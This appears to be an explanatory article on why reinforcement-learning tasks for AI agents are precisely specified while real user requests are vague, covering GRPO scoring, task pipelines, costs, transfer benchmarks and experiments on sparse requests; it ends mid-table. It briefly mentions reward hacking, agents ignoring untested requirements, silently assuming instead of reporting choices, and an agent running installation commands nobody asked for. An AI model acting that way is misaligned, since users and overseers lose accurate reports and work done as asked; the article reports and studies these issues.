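# Synthetic training tasks and real user requests: ambiguity, implicit context and clarifying questions in AI agents

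## What is a training task, and what is missing from a real request?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a web browser. Companies train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a program scores the attempts. The training prompts usually spell out what the agent must produce, because a program can only score a result against a definite standard. People who use agents at work instead send a line or two, leave out whatever seems obvious to them, and sometimes have not decided what they want. Researchers call such requests underspecified and ask whether training on complete instructions prepares an agent to handle them.

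### How reinforcement learning trains an agent

A language model writes by choosing one small piece of text at a time. A very large set of numbers, called its weights, determines how probable each choice is, and training changes these weights. Barber and Denain interviewed people at companies that build and buy training tasks, for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. They describe reinforcement learning as a loop in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an update to the weights makes the successful strategies more likely.

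*ARISE* (2026), a paper on this kind of training, puts the same thing formally. A task x comes from a collection of tasks D. At each step the agent has before it the instruction, its own earlier actions and whatever the environment returned after each of them, and it picks the next action, which is either a piece of text or a call to a tool. When the attempt is over, a grader turns the whole sequence of actions and responses, τ, into a number R(x, τ). Training adjusts the weights θ to raise the average of that number:

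J(θ) = E[R(x, τ)], with x drawn from D and τ produced by the agent.

The developer chooses both D and R. If no task in D calls for a certain behaviour, or if R does not depend on it, the behaviour does not affect the average, so training does not reinforce it.

A common way to do the update is to compare several attempts at the same prompt. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes one such method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an agent tries a task eight times, passes twice (score 1) and fails six times (score 0). The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update then makes the steps in the passing attempts more probable and the steps in the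 failures less probable. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every difference from the average is zero and, as Barber and Denain explain, the model learns nothing about which approach works.

The score applies to the whole attempt, so a well-judged question to the user and a pointless detour get the same credit if they occur in the same successful attempt. The difference between them can appear only over many attempts.

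### The parts of a task

A task consists of a prompt, an environment in which the agent acts, and a grader. (Usage varies a little. Barber and Denain count only the prompt and the grader as the task, because one environment can serve for hundreds of prompts.)

Their coding example is a bug repair. The environment contains a copy of a software project from when it had a known bug, and tools to read, change and run the code. The prompt tells the agent to fix the bug. The grader runs some tests that failed before the repair and must now pass, and others that passed before and must still pass. Their office example uses a copy of a spreadsheet program. The prompt asks for a pivot table, a kind of summary table, that shows revenue by region, and the grader compares the agent's table with a reference solution.

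A training task can be stored as a single row of data. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on a model from Prime Intellect, describes a dataset in which each row holds a prompt and whatever is needed to score the response, such as the correct answer or a set of test cases. The score may combine several functions with different weights, for example a check of the output's format and a language model's grade against a rubric (a list of criteria). When the score comes only from a fixed check, researchers call it a verifiable reward.

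### Four gaps in a ten-word request

A sales manager writes to her company's agent, "Clean up the customer list and send it to Ana." A colleague at the next desk would probably manage, but the agent, which has access to the shared drive, the address book and the mail program, has to settle several things first. Her request falls short in all three ways listed in *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), a study of how language models handle unclear questions: it leaves out crucial details, relies on unstated context and fits several interpretations.

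The names in the manager's request are ambiguous because each has two possible meanings, and the right result depends on which one she has in mind. The shared drive holds two customer lists, one that the sales team exported from its database last month and one that somebody keeps by hand. The address book has two Anas, Ana Ruiz in marketing and Ana Petrov at the printing firm that produces the company's brochures.

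"Clean up" is a different problem because the agent knows roughly what the phrase means, but not what would count as clean for this list. It doesn't know whether to remove duplicates, whether two rows are duplicates when the names match or when the email addresses match, or whether to keep customers who last ordered in 2019. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for turning precise tasks into vague ones, gives a similar example, "List top customers", where "top" could mean by revenue or by count. A request is underspecified when it omits information needed to decide what counts as success.

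Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, distinguish ambiguous requests, where it is unclear which problem the user means to pose, from underspecified ones, where the problem is clear but the facts needed to solve it are missing. They add that ambiguity is easier to notice because the competing readings are there in the request, whereas a missing fact leaves no trace and a model can silently fill in a likely value. That seems right for words with two senses but less so for names. If a request mentions "Ana", nothing in it suggests that there is a second Ana, and the agent will learn of her only if it opens the address book. An example in Pu and colleagues shows how hard it can be to notice a missing fact. Removing the age range from a request for all users between 18 and 34 leaves a request for all users, which still makes sense.

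Huang, Zhang and colleagues also measure how much information is missing. Their degree of underspecification, k, is the smallest number of unknown facts that together settle the answer, whatever those facts turn out to be. If the agent needs a rule for duplicates, a cut-off date for inactive customers and a format for phone numbers, k is 3. If it learns only the rule for duplicates, it still has to guess the other two.

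The company also has a rule against sending personal data by email, in a policy document on the same drive. The manager does not mention it, perhaps because she takes it for granted or has forgotten it. The rule is part of the request's implicit context. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) studies requirements that users expect an agent to respect without stating them, and that the agent can discover by exploring its surroundings. In one example, a user asks an agent to forward a project's email thread to a new vendor and expects it to remove the internal comments on pricing first. In another, a user wants old documents deleted to free up space, but does not mean the files of active projects or files without a backup.

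Nobody can tell implicit context from underspecification by the wording of a request alone. If the shared drive held a guide to keeping customer records, the meaning of "clean" would also be implicit context, because the agent could read it there. Without a guide, only the manager can supply the meaning.

Researchers use "ambiguity" and "underspecification" differently. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), a paper on question answering, counts a name that could refer to two things as one type of underspecification. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, a set of test tasks for agents, use "task underspecification" as the general term. They sort cases by whether information is ambiguous or missing, and by whether it concerns the goal, the context or the constraints on the agent's actions. Pu and colleagues define ambiguity and underspecification separately, yet their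 examples of underspecification include "Send the report to the team", where the reader cannot tell which team. A result about "underspecified tasks" in one paper may therefore rest on cases that another paper would exclude.

Suppose, finally, that the manager has not made up her mind. The customer list annoys her and she wants it tidier, but when the agent asks about a cut-off date, she says she isn't sure. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, argue that clarifying questions fail in such cases because the user does not yet have a fully formed preference to report. They describe a user who wants a personal essay in "a unique tone" but cannot say which. The user finds one draft too intimate and the next too distant, and only after several more turns discovers a preference for an essay that is emotionally restrained but still personally revealing. Similarly, the manager might see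 a version of the list without the old customers and realise that she would rather keep them and mark them as inactive.

The idea comes from research on design and writing, where people often work out what the problem is by looking at possible solutions. Kim and colleagues' formal model covers only part of this idea. The user in their model has leanings from the start, recognises them when the agent brings them up, and never abandons one afterwards. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a person with no initial direction would be more open to the agent's influence, but they do not model such a person.

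### Ask, look or assume

When a request is missing information, an agent can ask the user, look for the answer in its environment, or assume an answer and proceed. Huang, Li and colleagues describe the agent's decision in the same way. For the manager's request, the sensible choice depends on which information is missing.

The agent can often find out which Ana she means by looking. If she sent last quarter's list to Ana Ruiz, the message is still in her mailbox, and the agent can check it without taking up her time. The agent also needs to look for the rule on personal data, because it has little reason to ask about a rule it doesn't know exists. Only the manager knows what counts as a clean list, and may not have decided, so the agent must ask or assume. It could ask about everything, but Pu and colleagues point out that questions interrupt people, delay the work, and reduce trust when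 there are too many of them.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, distinguishes two kinds of assumption. An agent may recognise the gap, state its assumption and go ahead, or it may go ahead with no sign of having noticed the gap. If the agent tells the manager that it treated rows with the same email address as duplicates and kept all inactive customers, she can quickly correct it. If it makes the same choices without reporting them, she receives what looks like a finished job. Even a stated assumption helps only while she can still act on it, because the agent can produce the file again but can't take back a customer list it has already sent to a printing firm.

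### The same request as a training task

Somebody who wanted to turn this job into a conventional training task would have to close all the gaps in advance. The prompt might read:

> Open customers-2026 in the Sales folder and ignore customers-manual. Treat rows with the same email address as duplicates, ignoring capitalisation, and keep only the row with the most recent order. Delete every customer whose last order is earlier than 1 January 2024. Write phone numbers with the country code and without spaces. Change nothing else. Save the result in the same folder as customers-clean and leave the original file unchanged. Company policy forbids sending personal data by email, so do not attach the file. Give read access only to Ana Ruiz in marketing, and send her one email with a link to the file.

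The environment has a copy of a small company's shared drive with both lists and the policy document, an address book with both Anas, and a mail program that delivers nothing to the outside world. The list has 500 rows, including 30 surplus duplicates and 70 customers with no recent order that the task writer planted. The grader compares the agent's file with a reference file of 400 rows, confirms that the original has not changed, reads the access settings, and checks that the outbox contains exactly one message, to Ana Ruiz, with a link and no attachment. An attempt scores 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise. All this takes skilled work, and several people Barber and Denain interviewed put the price of a task at roughly $200 to $2,000.

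Published tasks can be just as detailed. In one from Huang, Li and colleagues, the agent only has to count the lines in a text file, but the full request names the file, defines a line as one that ends in a newline character, names the tool for submitting the result, requires a single integer with no other text, and lists the kinds of material the agent must not open. In one of the vaguer versions, the user asks for "a suitable summary" of the file.

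The long prompt about the customer list removes most of the judgement from the job. It resolves the ambiguity by giving the file name and Ana's surname, and it defines "clean" with three explicit rules. It also includes the policy on personal data, so the agent doesn't have to find it. There is no longer an undecided manager, because somebody had to decide everything before creating the reference file. An agent can earn full marks without asking a question or opening the policy document.

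A developer could keep the environment and the grader but restore the ten-word request. Huang, Li and colleagues build their tests this way, scoring the agent against the full specification even when it sees only part of it. They also score completion of the job separately from compliance with its restrictions, so an agent that mailed the right list to the right Ana as an attachment could do well on completion but fail on compliance. For training, restoring the short request would not work well on its own. Two lists, two Anas and, say, three notions of a clean list make twelve combinations. An agent that guessed would fail most of the time, and when it passed by luck, the update would reinforce the guess. An agent that asked would also fail, because it would get no reply.

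Developers get the reply from a user simulator, a second language model that plays the user. Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, say this model is usually prompted with a goal and a way of behaving, such as being concise. For the customer list, the simulator would be given the long prompt as its hidden intent, open with the ten-word request, and mention Ana's surname only if the agent asked for it.

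## Why do generated tasks resemble programming contest problems?

Many tasks for training agents have the same form as programming contest problems. In a contest, every competitor receives the same short statement, which describes the input, defines the required output and specifies what to do in awkward cases, such as when two answers are equally good. A judging program then runs each entry on hidden test cases. One reason for the resemblance is that developers make training tasks out of contest problems, which come with solutions and tests. But tasks that experts write from scratch look much the same, so the way graders and training updates work must explain the rest.

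### Programs that write puzzles

The tasks that take the least effort to produce are procedurally generated: one program makes the problems and another checks the answers. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) contains over 100 such generators, for subjects from algebra to graph theory. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) has 400 environments, each with a prompt template, a generator that fills it in and a verifier that scores the answer.

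Sorting is the simplest case. The generator draws a list of random numbers, and the template puts them into a prompt that asks for the same numbers in ascending order. The model can't run code, so it has to answer by reasoning. The verifier sorts the list with an ordinary program and compares the results. Each generator has a difficulty level, which for sorting sets the length of the list. When the model gets at least 90% of the problems right at the hardest level in use, that level goes up by one.

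A verifier can sometimes check an answer without having a solution. For Sudoku, the generator blanks out cells in a complete grid and the verifier checks the rows, columns and blocks, so any valid grid passes. For an integration problem, the generator creates a function, differentiates it and gives the model only the derivative, so neither the generator nor the verifier has to integrate.

One of Stojanovski and colleagues' design rules is that a task "requires no human judgment". Their generators vary the style of a prompt, through variable names, number formats and framing, without changing the difficulty. A sorting task that didn't specify the order would break the rule, because the verifier would reject a sensible answer for not following an instruction the prompt left out.

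### Contest problems with tools

Tasks that require tools are closer to office work than sorting a list in one's head. Du, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, create such tasks from competitive programming problems with known solutions. A language model splits each solution into small functions and rewrites these as tools. The agent then has to solve the problem by calling the tools instead of writing the program.

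In their worked example, the agent must find the number closest to a target in a sorted list. The list is 2, 5, 9, 14, 20 and the target is 8, but the agent sees neither at first. It has one tool that returns the target and the length of the list, another that returns the number at a chosen position, and a third that submits the answer. The agent looks up three positions and finds 9, 2 and 5. It then submits 9 and scores 1. Any wrong answer would score 0.

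The conversion can go wrong, so Du and colleagues check that each environment is solvable. They run the original solution on a set of test inputs to get the correct outputs, then have a language model write ten programs that use the tools to try to produce those outputs. They keep the environment if at least one of the ten programs passes every test. After further filtering by difficulty and number of tool calls, about 13,000 environments remained, with more than 80,000 starting configurations.

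The agent has to look for hidden information in these tasks, but it can learn from the tool descriptions what is hidden and how to get it. The agent in the customer-list example had no such pointer to the policy on personal data.

### Tasks inside real software projects

In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding agent at Microsoft on about 1,500 tasks set in real software projects. Their pipeline, TaskPilot, gives a language model a snapshot of a project, and the model writes together a problem statement, a reference patch (a code change that solves the problem) and hidden tests. As in the bug-repair example, the new tests must fail on the original code and pass once the patch is applied.

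The current version of the agent then attempts the task several times. For most of training, the target was a task the agent solves half the time. If a task is too easy or too hard, the pipeline can revise it and try again, or discard it.

Kim and colleagues showed the effect of a vague task statement by changing only its wording and keeping the code, the patch and the tests fixed. The task concerns a function that finds the narrowest interval containing a given share of a set of observations. The first version doesn't say whether an observation exactly on the edge of the interval counts as inside it, and the agent never passed the tests. Among the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, the interval from 1 to 2 contains two observations if both edges count, but only one if the right-hand edge does not. The second version, which the pipeline accepted, makes both edges count and defines the width,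 and the agent passed half the time. The third names the faulty class and method, gives an input that triggers the error and quotes the error message, and the agent always passed.

The "underspecified" version has 1,883 characters, compared with 2,398 for the accepted version and only 403 for the easy one. It is a long, careful specification that lacks a few definitions, and it has little in common with a request like "Clean up the customer list and send it to Ana." The contest form also doesn't depend on length or layout. In the last round of training, the task statements averaged 117 words, about half as many as in the round before, and almost never listed requirements as bullet points.

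Generated tasks are precise partly because their statements are often written after the solution. Kim and colleagues compare ten ways of producing tasks of this kind, including their own. Three take the statement from an issue that a person reported. The other seven generate it, mostly from the finished patch, the tests or the tests' output. A writer who has the tests can see which choices matter and mention every one, whereas a user writes before any solution exists and often doesn't know what choices it will involve.

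People who write tasks by hand aim for the same precision. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes 1,700 tasks that experts wrote for the data company Surge AI. In the 1,000 tasks set in software projects, the task statements include edge cases, exact interfaces, output formats and a list of what must stay unchanged. Each stated requirement has at least one check.

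### What a fixed check demands

If the target in the closest-number task were 7 instead of 8, 5 and 9 would be equally close, and the one-line description has no rule for ties. A check that stores a single answer would accept one and reject the other.

The task writer could fix this by adding a rule to the prompt, such as that the smaller number wins, or by making the check accept both answers, as the Sudoku verifier accepts any valid grid. Either way, a careful reader of the prompt can work out whether a given result will pass. The second fix works for ties because there are only two answers to allow. It wouldn't work for the customer list, because nobody can write down in advance every version that a manager might call clean.

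For a test to be fair, the prompt must specify what it checks, but the prompt can also contain requirements that no test checks. This was common in the FrogNano training tasks. Kim and colleagues extracted the requirements from the task statements and found that only 28% to 38% of them, depending on the round, matched at least one test. An agent could ignore many of the others without lowering its score.

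### Training needs attempts that differ

The update rule is another reason to use precise tasks. In GRPO, an attempt's advantage, A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R), is zero whenever all attempts at the prompt get the same score, so the computing time used on that group is wasted.

Mehta and colleagues work out how often this happens. If each of G attempts passes with probability q, the chance that all of them pass or all of them fail is

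q^G + (1 − q)^G.

For eight attempts this is under 1% when q is 0.5, but 43% when q is 0.1 and 66% when q is 0.05.

Vagueness lowers q without making the work any harder. Suppose the agent solves a task half the time, and three facts are then removed from the prompt, each removal leaving the agent with an even choice between two options. The tests still accept only one of the eight combinations, so q falls from 0.5 to about 0.06, and the share of wasted groups rises from under 1% to about 60%. Raising the group size to 64 attempts would cut that share to under 2%, but each group would take eight times as much compute, and its few passes would be largely lucky guesses.

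Developers therefore choose tasks by pass rate. People Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a minimum of about 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the agent passes around 70% of the time. Developers can't tell from a low pass rate whether a task is hard or vague. One founder warned that a task with no successes may be impossible, unless a second annotator has solved it blind. That annotator has to work from the prompt and the environment, so a blind solve also confirms that the prompt contains enough information to solve the task.

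Partial credit is another way to avoid useless groups. Mehta and colleagues score an attempt by the fraction of the new checks it passes, but give it zero if it breaks anything the existing tests cover. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 checks gets 0.25, so attempts in a group can get different scores even when none is complete. But this works best when the prompt divides into separate requirements with a check for each, which gives the task writer another reason to state every requirement explicitly.

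### A prompt with two readings

Suppose the target for the earlier list is 7 and the check accepts only 5, although 9 is equally close. The prompt has no rule for ties, and nobody is available to answer questions. The agent reads the list correctly in all eight attempts. It submits 5 in four attempts and 9 in three, and in the other it stops to ask which number the user wants if two are equally close.

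The mean score and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the four attempts that submitted 5 get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1. The attempts that submitted 9 were just as competent as those that submitted 5, and the one that asked was the only one to raise the problem. The seven guesses get an average advantage of (4 − 3) / 7, or about +0.14, while the question gets −1. The update makes guessing more likely relative to asking whenever some guesses pass and no question ever does.

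In the FrogNano set-up, the penalty for asking a question comes from the program that connects the model to its tools, which treats any reply without a tool call as the final answer. If the agent opens with a question in plain text, the attempt ends with the code unchanged. The new tests must then fail, because the pipeline only accepts tests that fail on the original code.

What the agent learns from its guesses depends on the other tasks. If the tests always favour the smaller number, the agent learns that convention. This can be useful, since real users share many conventions and would be annoyed by a question about each one. If half the tests favour the smaller number and half the larger, and nothing in the prompts distinguishes them, the training updates conflict and the agent can do no better than guess. In both cases, the agent gets no reward for noticing that there were two readings.

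A test score also can't distinguish an agent that plainly misread a request from one that chose the less popular of two fair readings, because both get zero. Kim and colleagues found that FrogNano sometimes failed because it misunderstood the request. For example, it took "-1 hour 30 minutes" to mean minus 60 plus 30 minutes instead of minus 90, which most people would call a mistake.

If the prompt is so vague that no attempt passes, as with the first version of the interval task, the agent learns nothing from it. TaskPilot then clarifies the statement or discards the task. This is sensible for teaching coding, but it also removes the cases from which an agent might have learned to notice missing information.

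### What a task costs

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that the cost of running a task should guide how much a developer spends on making it. They expected a single attempt to reach about 500,000 tokens (small pieces of text produced by the model) within a year. At $15 per million tokens and 64 attempts per task, one training run would cost $480 per task, and five runs would cost $2,400. A developer spending that much on computing would gain little by choosing a $100 task to save money. They predicted that AI companies would move away from procedurally generated tasks and instead pay a few thousand dollars per task.

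The three write for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, so the conclusion suits their business. Their $15 is the retail price of one model, Grok 4, and it overstates the cost to a company that couldn't have sold the same computing time to customers. Barber and Denain's later interviews only partly support them. The 18 people interviewed, many of them sellers, gave a usual range of $200 to $2,000, which is mostly below the prediction. A price of $20,000 was possible but rare.

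Automatically generated tasks aren't necessarily poor, either. Kim and colleagues tested their agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests. Training on the first 300 generated tasks raised its success rate from 39.4% to 49.1%, compared with 48.0% after training on about 300 real tasks filtered to suit the same agent. The model was small and the generator adjusted each task to it, so the result doesn't settle what a large company should buy. But it suggests that how well a task suits the agent can matter as much as where the task came from.

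Erdil and colleagues focus on how varied and informative tasks are, and don't discuss vague requests. Their arithmetic still applies to such requests, because eight failures use as much computing as eight attempts that teach something. Training on short requests also requires a simulated user, and somebody has to check that its answers are consistent with the grader. Barber and Denain's interviewees told them that maintaining quality while producing more tasks is already the main bottleneck. Barber and Denain also report growing interest in tasks where the agent talks with a user over several turns. But the requirement interviewees stressed most was protection against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. Reward hacking is easier to check for when the writer has stated exactly what the task requires.

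### Do the skills carry over?

Agents learn things from contest-like tasks that help them elsewhere, but the gains can be narrow. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 48.5% to 58.2%. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, went from 76.2% to 76.7%, a change smaller than the standard error.

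CodeGym had a broader effect. Du and colleagues tested their agents on τ-bench, where the agent has to satisfy an airline or shop customer, played by the language model GPT-4.1, while following a set of instructions. The success rate of a model with 32 billion weights rose from 26.8% to 31.2% on the airline tasks and from 41.4% to 54.4% on the retail tasks, an average gain of 8.7 points. The training had included no customers, which suggests that an agent can get better at dealing with users without training with one.

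The benchmark measures whether the agent completed the request, so the gain could come from better questions or from fewer mistakes with the tools. Du and colleagues read some of the agent's work and attribute the improvement to the trained agent planning its likely steps before it acts. On τ²-bench, a related test, the model with 32 billion weights gained 6 points, but a model with 14 billion lost 1.

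In October 2026, Mehta and colleagues published the largest test of transfer so far. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a large open-weight model, for one pass over the 1,700 expert-written tasks and compared it with the original model on six benchmarks. The benchmark tasks include fixing bugs, adding features, doing hard command-line jobs and, in SWE-Marathon, building complete systems, which takes an agent hours.

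| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

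Three of the six intervals include zero, and each score for the trained model comes from a single run. The combined evidence is stronger, because Mehta and colleagues estimate an average gain of 7 points, with an interval from 3 to 11, counting the two overlapping versions of Terminal-Bench once. They work at Surge AI, which sells such tasks. The study is good evidence that training on these tasks helps, but they didn't train a second copy of the model on cheaper tasks, so it can't show that the experts' work was worth the price.

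The change in the model's behaviour is more relevant to vague requests. In one benchmark task with 20 listed requirements, the original model built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, and 16 of 137 tests failed. The trained model put them where the requirements specified and passed every test. Mehta and colleagues conclude that it had learned to treat the specification as a contract. The reward favoured this behaviour, but it helps less when the user has sent only ten words.

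Another change might help more. On a physics task, the original model wrote a program that treated a two-dimensional problem as one-dimensional, then tested it on data built from the same assumption. The trained model made up a two-dimensional problem with a known solution as an independent check. A habit of testing assumptions would be valuable in an agent that receives vague requests. But while the agent can check an assumption about physics with a calculation, it can't write a test to find out whether the sales manager wants to keep her inactive customers.

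None of the six benchmarks includes a user who could give the agent a missing fact. They score the finished work, so they don't measure how often an agent notices that a request can be read in two ways, asks about it or reports what it assumed. To find out whether the training changed any of this, someone would have to remove a deciding fact from some of the tasks, provide a user who knows it, and compare the model before and after training. Mehta and colleagues didn't try this, and Kim and colleagues list "tasks with unclear requirements" among the cases where they haven't shown that their method works.

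## How do real requests differ from benchmark tasks, and what does the difference cost?

To compare benchmark tasks with real requests, researchers need records of what people send to agents, and most of these records belong to the companies that sell the agents. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) published what they describe as the first large public dataset of coding sessions between agents and real users. Other researchers have since used it to rewrite benchmark tasks to resemble real requests and measure how many more tasks agents fail as a result.

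### What developers send to coding agents

The sessions come from programmers who installed a logging tool from the company Entire. The tool records the user's messages, the agent's replies and every tool call. When the programmer commits code (saves it to the project's permanent history), the tool links the session to the commit and marks the lines that the agent wrote. Logs from public projects are also public, and Baumann and colleagues find them by searching GitHub, which hosts software projects. By September 2026 they had almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and more than 700 projects, with over 229,000 user messages and 2 million tool calls. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

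Only 12.1% of the messages ask for new code. Another 12.1% ask for help with debugging, 12.6% concern git (the program that manages a project's history), and 18.2% ask for an explanation of existing code. A language model assigned these labels from the text of each message alone. It labeled 31.5% of the messages "other", including some that are unclear without the earlier conversation.

Users often give the details after they have seen what the agent did. Baumann and colleagues had a language model sort the sessions by the user's behaviour. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal but corrects the agent on precise technical points. "Vague requesters" give broad instructions and leave the decisions to the agent. "Mind changers" switch goals partway through, which happened in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote practically all the code and 8.0% of the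 others. We can't tell from a log whether a nitpicker had a preference from the start or formed it on seeing the agent's work, so some nitpickers may resemble the undecided sales manager.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns, and in about 46% they corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. One user asked for a change to a README file, the document that introduces a project, and the agent started running installation commands. The user stopped it and sent the same request again, word for word. The request was clear, so more detail would probably not have helped. Baumann and colleagues count interruptions like this one separately from the 46%, but we still can't use that figure to work out how many requests were underspecified, because its corrections include messages that point out the agent's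 misunderstandings as well as messages that supply missing context. The 46% is also rough, because the small model that labelled the messages agreed with human annotators on only 79 of 100 when deciding whether a message was a complaint or correction.

Most sessions seem to end reasonably well. A language model rated them for success and gave 87.5% at least 50 points out of 100. But if the user gives up and never commits anything, the log doesn't reach the public project, so the worst sessions are probably missing. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 if users had abandoned a fifth of all sessions and each of those scored zero.

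The sample is also unusual because it consists of open-source developers who adopted a new tool early and agreed to publish their sessions. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project, and none come from private company code. People may write prompts more carefully when they know others can read them, so ordinary requests could be even vaguer, but the dataset can't confirm this.

### What a first request contains

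*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026), a study from Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, compared requests from SWE-chat with tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks built from real issue reports.

Kim and colleagues started from an earlier snapshot of SWE-chat with 5,851 sessions. They kept only the first request in each session, because the benchmarks give an agent one message with no follow-up. They then selected requests to create or debug code, which left 1,589. More than half of these were not the user's own writing, and removing them left 718 prompts.

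A language model, GPT-5.4, labelled the kinds of information in each prompt and in 1,229 benchmark statements. Every bug report needs a problem statement describing what is going wrong, including any error message. It may also describe the desired behaviour (what should happen instead), the steps that reproduce the bug, and the environment, such as the operating system and software versions. For a feature request, the problem statement describes what to add, and the user may also explain the motivation. For both types, a last category covers everything else, such as links and dates.

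| Information | Real prompts | Benchmark statements |
|---|---|---|
| *Bug fixes* | *427 prompts* | *845 statements* |
| Desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Reproduction steps | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Environment details | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Other information | 26.9% | 47.8% |
| *Feature requests* | *291 prompts* | *384 statements* |
| Motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% |
| Other information | 29.6% | 53.4% |

The problem statement appeared alone or with only some of this other information in 88% of the real prompts and 7% of the benchmark statements. About 87% of the real prompts were casual and half gave a direct instruction, while most of the benchmark statements were formal descriptions.

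Part of the gap comes from how benchmarks are built. For SWE-bench Verified, 93 programmers reviewed 1,699 tasks and removed those with unclear descriptions or unsuitable tests, leaving 500. Each SWE-Bench Pro task comes with a list of requirements describing the behaviour its tests check. Even so, issue reports can leave implicit some requirements that matter for the solution. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) covers 163 tasks from real issues, and its reference answers list an average of 4.5 such requirements per task.

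The figure of 88% describes what users type, which isn't always what the agent receives. Kim and colleagues removed 871 of the 1,589 requests, and 523 of those, a third of the total, were plans written by Claude Code. In its plan mode, the agent drafts a plan and the user can redirect it before it changes any code. Leaving these plans out makes sense in a study of how people write, but an agent that begins with one probably has more information than the user's original sentence provides.

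### The same tasks with less information

Few recorded sessions let researchers give agents real requests and test the results, which makes it hard to measure how sparse requests affect performance. For *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, Huang, Du and Lan (2026) set out to replay sessions from SWE-chat, starting with 8,866. They removed sessions with missing files, private dependencies, project states they couldn't restore or no real code changes, then dropped developers with fewer than three usable tasks, which left only 206 sessions from 13 developers.

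Kim and colleagues instead kept the benchmark tasks and changed the requests. They first removed GitHub's template headings from each issue, then sorted the sentences by type of information. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite the text in the casual, direct style of SWE-chat, leaving code, file names and error messages intact. They could then delete whole types of information without changing the project's code or the reference patch.

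This only works if the original statement has every type of information. Of the 1,229 tasks, 302 did. Another 101 were bug reports that lacked only the environment details, which Kim and colleagues filled in from the software the task runs in. They discarded 22 of these 403 tasks after a quality check, leaving 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests. Judging by DeepSeek V4 Pro's results, the 381 tasks they kept were somewhat harder than the ones they left out.

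The main test matched the proportions in SWE-chat. About three quarters of the tasks kept only the problem statement, and the rest also kept links and other information. One request became "Add a skip-checks option to the runserver command." The original issue would also have explained why somebody wanted the option.

Seven models attempted both versions of every task three times, all using the same simple agent program. Every model had a lower success rate on the realistic requests, by an average of 6.4 percentage points. On average, a model lost about one in seven of its successes. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the largest drop, from 53.9% to 45.9%, and MiniMax M3 had the smallest, from 34.1% to 30.1%. The average drop was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 points for feature requests.

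The agents hardly changed how they worked. For six of the seven models, the number of steps rose by an average of 1.8%, or about one extra step per task, and the cost rose by 6.2%. Kim and colleagues interpret this as the agents trying to make up for the missing information by exploring more. If so, they explored only a little more, considering how much information the researchers had removed.

They also report that the ranking of the models changed, which would matter to anyone choosing a model from a leaderboard. The evidence for this is much weaker than for the general fall, which appeared in all seven models. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, ahead of Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash, but the three had been within about a point of each other on the original tasks. The shift between MiMo and Qwen was 3.7 points (p = 0.04), and seven models form 21 pairs, so one such shift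 could easily be chance.

The fall of 6.4 points partly reflects how narrow the tests are, so its meaning for users is harder to judge. The tests check for the behaviour that the project's maintainers chose. When the request no longer describes that behaviour, an agent may fail the tests even if the user would have accepted its work.

Two other features of the experiment probably make the measured fall too small. Some SWE-Bench Pro tasks come with descriptions of the functions the agent must write, and Kim and colleagues left these in place, although a real user would seldom provide them. The models may also have seen the solutions during training. Jain (2026) reports in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that OpenAI found leading models could reproduce reference patches from SWE-bench Verified from memory. A model that has memorised the patch doesn't need the user to describe the desired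 behaviour. None of the seven models was among the strongest available, and the experiment doesn't show whether stronger ones would lose more or less.

### Which information mattered

Kim and colleagues removed one type of information at a time and tested four of the models at each stage to find out which deletions lowered performance. These are DeepSeek V4 Pro's results on the bug fixes.

| What the request contained | Tasks solved |
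|---|---|
| Original statement | 59.4% |
| The same information in a casual style | 57.8% |
| Without links and other additional information | 55.9% |
| Also without environment details | 56.6% |
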